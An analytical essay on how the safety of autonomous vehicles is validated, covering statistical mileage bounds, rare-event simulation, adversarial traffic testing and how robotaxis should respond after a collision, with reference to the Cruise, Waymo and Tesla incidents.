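Suppose design reviews and track tests give them a confidence of θ that the event rate is at most ε. They want to show that it is at most *p*, a less demanding limit. Many prior beliefs are consistent with their claim. The least favourable one puts all of θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where a dangerous system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* event-free miles, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then at least

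θ exp(−ε*n*) / [θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*pn*)].

If *p* is one event per 100 million miles and ε is one per billion, the miles needed for 95 percent confidence depend heavily on θ.

| Initial confidence θ | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |

All of the reduction in required driving comes from θ, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence for that number. If engineers are 90 percent confident because they haven't thought of a failure, they will get a reassuring answer that the evidence doesn't support. They also have to claim in advance a rate, ε, that is lower than the rate they want to demonstrate, *p*. If the two are equal, the formula returns θ however far the cars drive.

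A single event is even more damaging because it reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The least favourable prior now puts θ at a rate of zero, which the event has disproved. To get a useful answer after an event, engineers must also have stated the lowest rate they believe the system could have. The formula also shares the 3/*n* rule's weakness of assuming a constant rate and independent events.

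### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value methods estimate the rate of collisions from the much larger number of near misses. Suppose a developer logs every encounter in which a car comes within one second of hitting someone, and *y* is the amount by which the gap falls below one second. A collision means that *y* has reached 1. For large enough values, theory says that *y* should approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which gives a collision rate of

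*r* × (1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where *r* is the rate of near misses, σ describes how widely *y* varies, and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes *r* × exp(−1/σ). Engineers estimate σ and ξ from the logged encounters.

With invented values of 100 near misses per million miles and a σ of 0.1 seconds, small changes in ξ make an enormous difference.

| ξ | Estimated collision rate |
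|---|---|
| −0.05 | One per 10 billion miles |
| 0 | One per 220 million miles |
| 0.1 | One per 10 million miles |

With 400 near misses, the 95 percent margin of error on ξ is about ±0.1, so the same log is consistent with any row of the table. More data would narrow the range. Moving the threshold closer to a collision would make the theory fit better but leave fewer near misses to analyse.

The method is also valid only if collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses. That may be a reasonable assumption for a car that brakes slightly too late, but it fails for a car that stops after a collision and then moves off because its software has misjudged where the impact was. A million close passes would provide no information about how the software responds to a collision, because none of them would have triggered that response.

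Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving needed to validate residual risk, the risk that remains after a developer has taken its safety measures. They started from the emergency braking example in ISO 21448, which divides the total distance people drive by the number of rear-end collisions and uses a Poisson model to convert this to a test distance. For highly automated vehicles, the same approach gives distances that no test programme could cover. They judged each method partly by whether its reduction in driving could be quantified and what might make its result invalid. Several methods looked promising, but all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

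### Do rare events get too much attention?

Validation effort might be better spent on ordinary traffic if most crashes happen there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write that over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes involve no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing should cover basic driving skills as well as edge cases, and they propose a test for each.

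The figure comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding's study of 2,100 crashes and seems to combine two of its results. About 5 percent of the crashes happened at work zones or the scenes of earlier incidents, and 1.8 percent involved inattention or poor driving, which leaves about 93 percent. Nearly half of the vehicles (1,001) had only driver-assistance systems and a human responsible for the driving, so the sample is a poor guide to robotaxis.

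In 94 percent of the crashes, people had minor injuries or none. If we count each of those crashes as one unit of harm and each of the others as 100, the remaining 6 percent account for 86 percent of the harm. The weight of 100 is invented but modest. The share of crashes in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of where most of the harm comes from.

The mix of crashes also doesn't show which conditions are dangerous unless we know how much driving takes place in each. If work zones make up 1 percent of miles and 5 percent of crashes, each mile through one is about five times as risky as the average mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of driverless crashes with that of human crashes without using mileage, and states that such a comparison can't measure crash rates.

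Very rare events can also happen in "ordinary conditions". The Cruise collision happened at a city junction with working traffic lights, so a database could easily list it as a crash in ordinary road conditions. A column for weather or road type wouldn't record that the car moved again after stopping.

Liu and colleagues are still right that routine driving needs testing. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, close to half the total. But common problems show up quickly in a large fleet. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a flaw that caused a crash every million miles would show up about 15 times a month. A flaw that made a car drag a person every 100 million miles would show up about twice a year, and someone would be injured each time.

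## Can simulation find severe cases that driving has not shown?

On real roads, engineers may learn of a flaw like Cruise's only after it has injured someone. In a simulator, they can repeat a dangerous situation as often as their budget allows without hurting anyone. Some simulation methods estimate how often a severe event would happen in ordinary traffic, while others only look for ways to make the vehicle fail. Both can find failures that no fleet has encountered yet, but only failures that arise from things someone has built into the simulator.

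### The cost of waiting for a crash

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, reproduces ordinary traffic many times and counts the crashes. If the chance of a crash in one run is a small number *P*, the estimate from *n* independent runs has a relative standard error of about

1/√(*nP*).

Here *nP* is the expected number of crashes, so reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 100 crashes. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 million per run, that requires about a billion runs.

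In a recent test at the University of Michigan, Liu and colleagues simulated about 3,500 laps of an urban test route in 936 hours, using several cloud servers. At that pace, a billion laps would take about 30,000 years. A developer could rent more servers or simplify the simulation, but it would have to run the laps again after every software release.

### Making danger common and correcting for it

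Rare-event simulation makes dangerous moments more frequent and then corrects the estimated rate for having done so. The usual correction is importance sampling. Let *x* stand for everything that varies between runs, mainly what the other road users do, and let *p*(*x*) be its probability in ordinary traffic. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the run contains a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of a crash is then

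*P*(*A*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*),

summed over every possible *x*. Engineers choose another distribution, *q*(*x*), in which danger is more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*P*(*A*) = Σ *q*(*x*) *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = E_*q*[*I*(*x*) *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)],

where E_*q* is the average over runs drawn from *q*. So engineers simulate the more dangerous traffic, give each crash the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and divide the total weight by the number of runs.

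Here is an invented example in which a robotaxi crashes only when another car suddenly cuts in front of it.

| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sudden cut-in per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of a crash after a cut-in | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected crashes in a million runs | 0.1 | 500 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Total weight divided by runs | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

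The altered traffic produces 5,000 times as many crashes, and the weights correct the estimated crash rate for this increase. Simulating the 100 crashes needed for a 10 percent error takes 200,000 runs instead of a billion.

The method works this well only when engineers have made the right events more common. Suppose a mattress also falls off a lorry once in 10 million ordinary runs and always causes a crash, which doubles the true crash rate. The engineers didn't think of mattresses, and half of their runs go to cut-ins, so a mattress falls in only one run in 20 million. They have a 99 percent chance of never seeing one in 200,000 runs, and they would then report half the true rate with a margin of error of about 10 percent. If a mattress does fall, that one crash has a weight of 2, and the estimate is about 50 times too high.

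Statisticians still call this estimate unbiased because it would be right on average over many repetitions. But a developer that does the exercise once and gets a reassuring estimate with a narrow margin of error can't tell from that result whether the exercise missed a severe case, such as a mattress in the road.

### Training the other drivers

Ordinary traffic involves many road users making choices every fraction of a second, so it isn't obvious which choices a simulation should make more common. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, proposed leaving nearly all traffic behavior unchanged and making occasional hostile changes. A nearby car drives normally for most of a run, then swerves or brakes when this could cause a crash.

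Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose those moments. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, had worked poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is safe and gives the network no information about crashes. The researchers discarded the safe moments and trained on the rest. They also designed the reward to reduce the variance of the final estimate, because a network rewarded simply for crashes might have learned to produce only a few easy ones.

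The basic experiment simulated 400 metres of driving on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30 percent took 190 million runs with ordinary simulated traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The vehicle crashed in 0.32 percent of the runs with trained traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic.

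By these figures, the 91,000 altered runs contained about 290 crashes, while plain simulation needs only about 30 crashes for the same precision. The weights vary so much from crash to crash that ten altered crashes provided roughly as much information as one ordinary crash. The saving also depends on trip length. It fell to a factor of about 940 for 25-kilometre drives, because long trips already contain more danger.

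Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, in virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, and calculated that plain testing would have taken over 20 million runs on each. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from the university's test facility, calls this setup a mixed reality environment.

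These results are strong evidence that the weights recover the crash rate of the simulated traffic, but they can't show that this rate matches a real highway's. Plain simulation and importance sampling use the same traffic model, so both would give the same wrong answer if the model were wrong.

### Two tests of an open-source driving system

Liu and colleagues have since made this method part of a test that an outside organisation could give to any automated vehicle without seeing its software. They tried the test on Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of the Mcity track, with daytime traffic, sunny or cloudy weather and a 30 mph speed limit.

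Their *Behavioral Competency Test* resembles a driving test for people and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. For the cut-in test, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake in each possible case. They compared this with how hard human drivers braked, and classed a case as high-risk if it required harder braking than about 99 percent of the drivers used. They left out cases that were trivially easy or impossible, ran each remaining case three times, and failed the vehicle on a skill if it collided even once.

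Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 tests. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79 percent of runs. When oncoming vehicles drifted into its lane, it collided with them in 71 percent of runs.

Four of the 14 verdicts differ from those in a May 2025 version of the study, although the total was six in both. In the earlier version, Liu and colleagues failed the system on cut-ins and on cars drifting over from the next lane, and passed it on turning left and merging into a roundabout. They changed many of the test cases between versions, but the roundabout test had 40 cases both times. Passing one set of cases apparently doesn't guarantee passing another.

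The *Driving Intelligence Test* puts the vehicle into continuous traffic and estimates a crash rate. Standard traffic models produce no crashes because their drivers always react in time, so the researchers gave each simulated driver a small chance, at every moment, of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours. They adjusted these chances to fit crash records from Michigan. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This match is limited evidence of the model's accuracy because the researchers had tuned it to the same records. Predicting crashes in a city whose data they hadn't used would be a better check.

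To speed up the test, the software examines every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle could make. It multiplies each manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the hostile one, and its dangerous manoeuvres become up to 3,000 times more likely. If a driver at an intersection naturally had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous manoeuvre, the chance would rise to 3 percent, and the software would divide the run's weight by 3,000 if the driver made it.

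The tester can't see inside the vehicle, so the software uses a model of human driving to estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous. This probably works well for situations that are hard for everyone. But developers most need a simulator to reveal manoeuvres that a human driver would handle easily and this particular vehicle handles badly. Like the mattress, these get little or no boost.

Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the figure is a poor guide to robotaxis. It does show that the test can detect an unsafe driving system in a manageable number of laps.

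The laps also exposed specific failures. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. When aggressive drivers ignored its right of way, it didn't brake until they were in its path, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in a junction on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Autoware's manual already listed this last weakness, but the roundabout failure was new, and the developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

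That failure is good evidence that simulation can find something nobody was looking for. It occurred only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other, so a scripted roundabout test could easily have missed it. This sensitivity to position is also a problem for the Behavioral Competency Test, which assumes a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones.

In the May 2025 version, Liu and colleagues explain that their crash rate excludes runs in which the vehicle got stuck on the route. That is reasonable for an estimate of crashes, but it leaves out the dangers of a stopped robotaxi.

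### Searching for failures without a rate

A developer that only wants to know how its vehicle can fail doesn't need weights. It can search directly for trouble.

| Method | Input | Search step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and a set of disturbances, such as pedestrian movements or sensor noise | A learning program chooses disturbances moment by moment, with rewards for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances | A fairly likely path to a failure |
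| Optimisation | Roads, weather, road users and a measure of danger | Software changes the scenario, runs it, and keeps the changes that increase the danger | Scenarios with collisions or near misses |
| Language model | A written description of a hazard | The model writes simulator code, and engineers vary the speeds and distances | A test that runs in many variants |
| Diffusion model | Recorded traffic | The model turns random noise into plausible movements, with guidance towards danger | New movements for the surrounding traffic |

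Feng and colleagues gave their network a task similar to adaptive stress testing. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest the one being tested and chose one of 33 actions for each of them every tenth of a second. It earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The network made no progress when it trained on every moment, but it learned to cause more crashes after the researchers removed the 99.3 percent of moments that weren't critical. In one crash, three cars together boxed in the tested vehicle. The reward didn't depend on how likely the behaviour was, so some of these crashes may need teamwork that real drivers hardly ever show. Adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by rewarding likely disturbances.

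*Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, examines DeepScenario, a large public dataset of driving scenarios found by optimisation. DeepScenario's creators ran Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, on simulated San Francisco roads. They used random search, greedy search and reinforcement learning to find scenarios with a short time to collision, a small distance to obstacles or jerky motion. They collected 33,530 scenarios, including 1,050 with collisions. Because the search favoured dangerous scenarios and kept no weights to correct for this, the 3 percent with collisions is not a crash rate.

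Language models mainly save engineers the work of writing test code. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) had a model turn descriptions from a hazard analysis into programs for the driving simulator CARLA. Across 200 scenarios, 94.2 percent of the code ran without syntax errors, and they scored its match to the descriptions at 91.5 percent. A program that runs but tests the wrong thing is more worrying than one that fails to run, because it can lead engineers to record a pass for a scenario they haven't tested.

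They also report covering 100 percent of their parameter space with over 1,000 runs. The space has five parameters, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, each with between five and nine values. The index counts a value as covered if it appears in any test, so nine well-chosen tests could earn a perfect score. The values can be combined in 15,120 ways, of which 1,000 tests can cover at most 7 percent. Chandra Shekar and Arab separately report testing 87 percent of the combinations they considered critical. A bigger problem is that the space only includes pedestrians who start at least 10 metres away and move at 0.5 metres per second or faster. The woman in San Francisco landed about 6.6 metres in front of the robotaxi and was no longer walking, so even testing every combination would not have included her case.

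Finding a failure in a search proves that it can happen, but an empty search proves much less. Engineers can also combine searching with counting. If a search finds the falling mattress, they can make mattresses more common in *q* and then estimate how often mattresses cause a crash.

### What the traffic model leaves out

Simulation can estimate how often a severe event occurs only if the traffic model includes that event. Suppose the model's designers left out pedestrians thrown by one car into the path of another. The simulation will then never produce this event, even if engineers alter the traffic to make rare events more common. Engineers could add such a pedestrian by hand, and might see the vehicle fail badly. But the event's probability in the model of ordinary traffic, *p*(*x*), is still zero, so the crash gets a weight of zero and the estimated crash rate doesn't change.

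Simulations can leave out large parts of the driving environment. Feng and colleagues say they mainly modelled two layers of a six-layer scheme for describing driving scenarios, the moving objects and the shape of the road. The other layers include weather and temporary changes to the road, and Waymo's 2026 recalls, for flooded roads and freeway construction zones, involved conditions from those layers. The Driving Intelligence Test of Autoware likewise took place in daytime and good weather, and the crash types it reports are all collisions between vehicles, so its crash rate could not have included a night-time collision with a pedestrian.

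Engineers can add a missing event to a simulation if they have some idea of how often it happens, perhaps from hospital or police records. Any uncertainty about that frequency carries over to the result. If the records leave a tenfold range for the frequency, the estimated rate of harm from that event also varies tenfold, even after a billion runs.

### Do synthetic crashes resemble real ones?

Song and colleagues compared 1,049 of the DeepScenario collisions with 282 real autonomous-mode collisions that companies had reported to California's DMV by June 2023.

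| Share of collisions | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5% | 49% |
| With unusual road conditions | 3% | 0% |
| Rear-end | 63% | 41% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

Half of the synthetic crashes happened in rain because the creators used sunny and rainy weather about equally. None involved roadworks or holes in the road because the simulator couldn't represent them, and none could involve cyclists because the creators left them out.

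A search for severe cases doesn't have to reproduce real frequencies, so the extra pedestrians are arguably an advantage. The real records contained one pedestrian collision, in daylight. DeepScenario had 49 at night under street lights. Cruise's collision, four months after the real data ended, fell into that broad category, which simulation had already covered and the driving record had not. But the study compared only weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and collision type, not what the car did after the collision.

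When the frequencies do matter, developers need to know whether the synthetic crashes are similar enough to real ones. In *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation*, Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025) decide in advance how large a difference they can ignore, and accept two datasets as equivalent on a measure only if the 95 percent interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. The usual significance test is poorly suited to this because, with only ten crashes in each group, it would often find no significant difference between very different groups.

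They tried this on 5,000 modelled rear-end crashes representing the United States and 866 reconstructed ones from Germany. A significance test found no significant difference in severity, measured by the sudden change in the front car's speed, but severity failed the equivalence test. The front car's braking differed significantly but passed the equivalence test because the difference was small enough to ignore. The other two measures, the rear car's braking and the last moment it could have avoided the crash, also failed.

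Wu and colleagues chose their margins purely for illustration, so these results don't show that either dataset is unsuitable. The useful part of their method is setting the margins before making the comparison, because a developer who sets them after seeing it can make almost any simulator pass.

Another approach scores the realism of each scenario separately. In *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024) tested the automatic braking of 13 vehicles on a track, using scenarios chosen for severity as well as frequency. To check realism, they measured how much they had to adjust a model trained on large amounts of driving data before it reproduced the behaviour in a scenario. They treated scenarios that needed smaller adjustments as more realistic.

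The realism score replaces a subjective judgement with a number, but that number may be misleading for rare, severe events. A model trained on everyday driving would need a large adjustment to reproduce a person tumbling over a car's roof, so the San Francisco collision would probably have received a low score before it happened. A low score is therefore a reason to review a scenario rather than delete it.

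### Most runs end at first contact

Most of these tests stop at the impact, so even a perfect traffic model would not have revealed what made the Cruise collision so severe. In the Behavioral Competency Test, a run ends when a collision occurs or is no longer possible, except in the traffic-light test. In the Driving Intelligence Test, Liu and colleagues reset the lap after a crash. Feng and colleagues also end their training runs at a crash. Wu and colleagues compared data from the five seconds before impact. DeepScenario's files describe three seconds of driving, and some end before the collision.

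The Driving Intelligence Test would have counted the whole Cruise event as one crash. The test grades severity by the difference in speed at impact, and its highest grade starts at 15 mph. The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, so it would have received the highest grade whether or not it then dragged her.

Stopping a simulation at the crash makes sense when the aim is to estimate how often a vehicle crashes, because the outcome is already known and resetting saves computing time. Engineers could instead let the run continue and record whether the vehicle moves, how far, and whether anyone is underneath. This is useful only if the simulator accurately models several things that matter much less before a crash.

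Simulators can get *contact physics* wrong. The creator of DeepScenario told Song and colleagues that the simulator could throw a car into the air abnormally after a collision. This fault hardly affects a study of whether vehicles collide, but it would ruin a study of what they do next. The Cruise robotaxi stopped only because the woman's body resisted its motion, so a simulator with the wrong friction between a body, a car and the road would miscalculate how far the car dragged her.

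The sensors matter just as much. In the Autoware tests, the researchers bypassed the perception software and gave the driving software the true position of every object. If Cruise had tested its collision response this way, the software would have been given the woman's position, and the car would have passed the test. To reproduce the failure, a simulator has to model what the sensors detect of a person lying against the bumper when the car's body hides part of her. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding sensor simulation.

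A simulator also has to model human reactions. In the cut-in test, the other car keeps a constant speed and does not react to the vehicle being tested, which makes the test easy to repeat on a track. This simplification is harmless for a few seconds, but after a collision, bystanders may run towards the car, other drivers may swerve around it, and a remote assistant may be trying to understand a video clip. Traffic models built from ordinary driving contain little or nothing about such behaviour.

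Mixed reality doesn't solve these problems, because a virtual car can't push a real one and a virtual pedestrian can't get caught under it. A car can hit a physical dummy, however. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla using a child dummy on a small robotic platform, and the car stopped in time in every case. The platform is low enough for a car to drive over without damaging it. This design suits tests of whether a car avoids a child, but engineers need a dummy that can get stuck under a car to test what the car does with someone there.

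## What should a robot do after a collision, and how is that tested?

Post-collision behaviour covers everything a robot does from first contact until people are safe and someone releases the scene. Cruise's robotaxi made its worst decision in this phase, a twentieth of a second after stopping. Most simulations end at impact, so developers have to test this phase separately. They first have to specify what a good response is.

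### From contact to release

The response breaks down into seven steps. The pass criteria in the table are suggestions with invented numbers, not an existing standard.

| Step | What the robot can use | Likely error | Possible pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect contact | Accelerometers, wheel speeds, microphones, pressure strips in the bumper | A soft body at low speed barely registers | The car registers every contact with a dummy, down to walking pace |
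| Classify it | Objects tracked just before contact, direction of the shock | The software picks the wrong object or the wrong part of the car | "Unknown" leads to the same response as "person" |
| Locate everyone nearby | A list of people tracked in the last ten seconds, low-mounted sensors | The software forgets a person who drops out of view | The car treats anyone missing from the list as possibly underneath |
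| Hold or move | Brakes, position, estimate of the danger of staying | The car pulls over by default | The wheels don't turn while a dummy is underneath, unless staying is more dangerous |
| Call for help | Mobile link, cabin speakers | Staff see a short clip, and each person assumes that someone else has called | Staff have live video within 10 seconds and call emergency services within 60 |
| Make the car safe for rescuers | Door latches, motor cut-off, parking brake | Doors stay shut without power, or the car can still drive | Rescuers can open every door, and the motor can't turn the wheels |
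| Release the car | Crews at the scene, remote staff | Staff clear the car from video alone | The car stays put until someone at the scene has looked underneath |

Mistakes early in the sequence affect later steps. Cruise's software detected the contact but placed it on the wrong part of the car, which is why the car moved. The third step could have caught this mistake. The software had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds and lost her two seconds before contact, so a count of the people nearby would have shown that one was missing. That is a good reason to keep the car stopped, even when the software can't work out where the person went.

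Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the company's procedures in a Passenger Safety Plan, which the CPUC (2026) approved in August. When the car's software detects a possible collision, Waymo's staff get an immediate notification. They check on the riders, ask about injuries, and call 911 if anyone needs medical help. They also use the car's cameras to find out why the trip stopped and, if possible, help the car continue, for example by routing it around an obstruction or through a multi-point turn. They can play recorded messages outside the car, including one that asks people to back up. A code on the window connects emergency crews to a hotline, and staff can authorise police to drive the car manually.

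As written, the plan protects passengers fairly well. But its passage on interrupted trips doesn't mention checking for a person under or against the car before it moves, and a multi-point turn would be especially dangerous to anyone there. The plan is for passengers, and Waymo has separate protocols for police, so its staff may well make this check. The check should still be a written condition for any help that sets the car in motion.

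### When to hold and when to move

Measure harm on a scale where one death counts as 1. Let *p* be the chance that a person is under the car, *H* the expected harm from moving over them, and *S* the expected harm from staying. If moving is otherwise harmless, it costs *pH* on average, while staying costs *S*. The car should hold when *pH* is greater than *S*, or

*p* > *S*/*H*.

Suppose a stop in a city lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, perhaps because another car hits the stopped one, and moving over a person kills them half the time. Then *S* is 0.0001, *H* is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.0002, so the car should stay stopped if there is more than a 1 in 5,000 chance that someone is underneath.

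That threshold is very low. When a car has hit a pedestrian and lost sight of her, the chance that she is underneath must be far above it, so the car should stay where it is. After a scrape with a parked van on an empty street, the chance may be far below it, and the car can pull over. Waymo's default of pulling over after a collision suits the scrape, but by this calculation it needs an exception whenever a person was nearby.

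The threshold depends on where the car has stopped. The values of *S* below are invented, and *H* is 0.5 throughout.

| Where the car stands | *S* | Hold if the chance of a person underneath exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet side street | 0.00001 | 1 in 50,000 |
| City lane | 0.0001 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Freeway lane at night | 0.01 | 1 in 50 |
| Railway track, train approaching | 0.2 | 2 in 5 |

Nobody knows these values precisely, but on most streets the uncertainty hardly affects the decision. Even if *S* in a city lane were ten times higher, the threshold would be only 1 in 500, and a car that had just hit a pedestrian should still hold its position.

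On a track the answer can reverse. With a 5 percent chance that someone is underneath, the car should hold in every row except the last. The simple formula also breaks down there, because it assumes that staying is equally harmful whether or not anyone is under the car, and a train would hit that person too. Let *S*₁ be the harm from staying when someone is underneath and *S*₀ the harm when nobody is. The car should then hold when

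*p*(*H* − *S*₁) > (1 − *p*)*S*₀.

If *S*₁ is larger than *H*, the left side is negative, and the car should move however high the probability that someone is there. For example, moving is the better choice if a train is seconds away and would almost certainly kill the trapped person, while moving the car would kill them half the time. This is an ugly rule to write into software, because a car that falsely detected a train would move with someone trapped, as the Cruise car did.

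Stopping the train is much better. On 7 January 2026, a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix with trains approaching from both directions. According to IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks*, the passenger got out, and a few seconds later the car reversed along the tracks. According to a statement from the rail operator in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Goes Off The Rails Figuratively By Going On The Rails Literally*, a rail employee had noticed the car and alerted the control centre. The operator said that trains from the two directions exchanged passengers and turned back, and that the scene was clear by 9:15 a.m.

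Holding the trains reduces *S*, so a car with someone underneath it can stay where it is. In Phoenix, holding the trains depended on a rail employee happening to see the car. A developer could instead give its remote staff the number of every rail control centre in the service area, and test how quickly they get through.

A couple of metres can also change *S* completely. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo stopped between a lowered crossing gate and the tracks as a train went past, with the gate arm resting on its roof. ABC News' *Waymo vehicle stops inside railway crossing gate* (2026) reports that no passengers were on board. Waymo described a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres short of the tracks, in a statement carried by Newswav's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm*. If that distance is right, the car was clear of the train and staying there was probably sensible.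 Stopping three metres further on would have been a disaster. The car therefore has to determine its position relative to the rails, and tests should place it both in the train's path and clear of it.

### Seeing under the car

A robotaxi's main sensors point outwards from its roof and body, so the car itself blocks their view of the ground beneath it. Engineers could add low cameras, short-range radar or heat sensors to cover the underside, but each has a weakness. For example, mud can cover a low camera, and warm tarmac can mask a person's body heat.

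Resistance to motion is another clue, and it eventually stopped the Cruise car. A rule that stops the car at the first unexplained resistance would have shortened the dragging but couldn't have prevented it, because the car has to move before it can detect resistance.

The calculation shows how reliable a check must be before the car can act on it. Suppose a car has hit a pedestrian and there is a 5 percent chance that she is underneath. An underside sensor that misses one person in ten, and never raises a false alarm, detects nothing. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance is

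0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5 percent.

That is still about 26 times the threshold for a city lane. To get below it, the sensor would have to miss fewer than about one person in 260. If each sensor missed one person in ten and their errors were independent, two sensors would not be enough, but three would. In practice their errors would probably overlap, since a person lying behind a wheel may be hidden from all three.

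Such sensors are therefore more useful for deciding that a car should stay stopped than for deciding that it can move. If one detects a leg, the car should stay where it is. After a collision with a pedestrian, the car should not move until somebody has looked, even if the sensor detects nothing.

### What a ten-second wait is worth

We can estimate the value of Koopman's brief wait for remote assistance in an unclear case. Suppose the car detects an unexplained bump, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is underneath. A remote assistant watching the video would spot that person 90 percent of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If a full stop lasts ten minutes and its risk builds up evenly, the first ten seconds account for one-sixtieth of *S*.

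| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Move at once | 0.0005 |
| Stay for the full ten minutes | 0.0001 |
| Wait ten seconds, then follow the advice | 0.00005 |

Waiting ten seconds cuts the expected harm of driving off by about 90 percent and is about twice as good as staying for the full ten minutes. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile even when the chance that a person is underneath is as low as 1 in 270,000, which would include most minor bumps.

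This advice doesn't hold when the chance is higher. If the car has hit a pedestrian and the chance is 5 percent, following an assistant's all-clear gives an expected harm of about 0.0025, 25 times the harm of staying. When the chance is above roughly 1 in 500, someone at the scene has to look before the car moves. Even 90 percent may be too high for a view as brief as the one the Cruise staff had.

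Stanford CIS speculates that a power cut could take down wireless networks and leave robotaxis without remote assistance. The car therefore needs a rule for what to do when no reply comes. In most places it should stay where it is by default, but a car on a railway track can't wait. The software shouldn't treat a missing reply as confirmation that it is safe to move in either case.

### Two robotaxis that drove through barriers

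On 17 November 2026, a Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks near a station in downtown San Diego while the crossing gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. The car reversed through the gate arm, damaging the barrier, and cleared the tracks, according to *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents. The entry cites Fox News among its sources and lists no collision with a train. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026), published by the public broadcaster KPBS, reported that local transport officials wanted more control over driverless cars after an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

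Reversing seems to have been the right choice. A broken gate arm is minor compared with a collision with a train, and there is no sign that anyone was under the car. The main danger was hitting someone who might have been standing behind the gate, as people do near a station, so the car needed a clear view to the rear. The register doesn't record whether anyone was on board or whether remote staff were involved, so the software may not have made the decision.

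The real failure came earlier, when the car got stuck on the rail tracks. San Diego's transit agency had already warned about this risk. In its safety plan, which the CPUC had approved about three months before, Waymo says it designs its cars to avoid stopping on tracks, even in heavy, slow-moving traffic, and tests some crossings individually.

In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Tesla robotaxi turning right into a street corner that plastic posts had closed to cars since at least February 2024. Press reports based on the video describe the car's movements differently. According to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*, the car sat in the enclosed corner for several seconds, couldn't reverse out, and pushed between two posts. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, it crept forward, backed up, crept forward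 again and then drove through. Both say the car hit the posts, and TechRadar says it then continued its journey.

The car had paused at the posts, so it had probably detected them. *Teslin Robotaxi zapeljal skozi cestno zaporo* (2026), in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, reports that experts blame the car's decision-making and its lack of detailed maps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 is more careful in *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026), noting that the video can't show why the car drove on or whether a remote operator stepped in.

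Whoever made the decision, the car had much less reason to move than the one in San Diego. It was standing in a space closed to traffic, so *S* was low, and no train was coming. The posts were there to protect pedestrians, who might well be standing on the other side. The car could have waited several minutes for help without much inconvenience to anyone except the passenger. After the thud, it should have stopped again to determine what it had hit.

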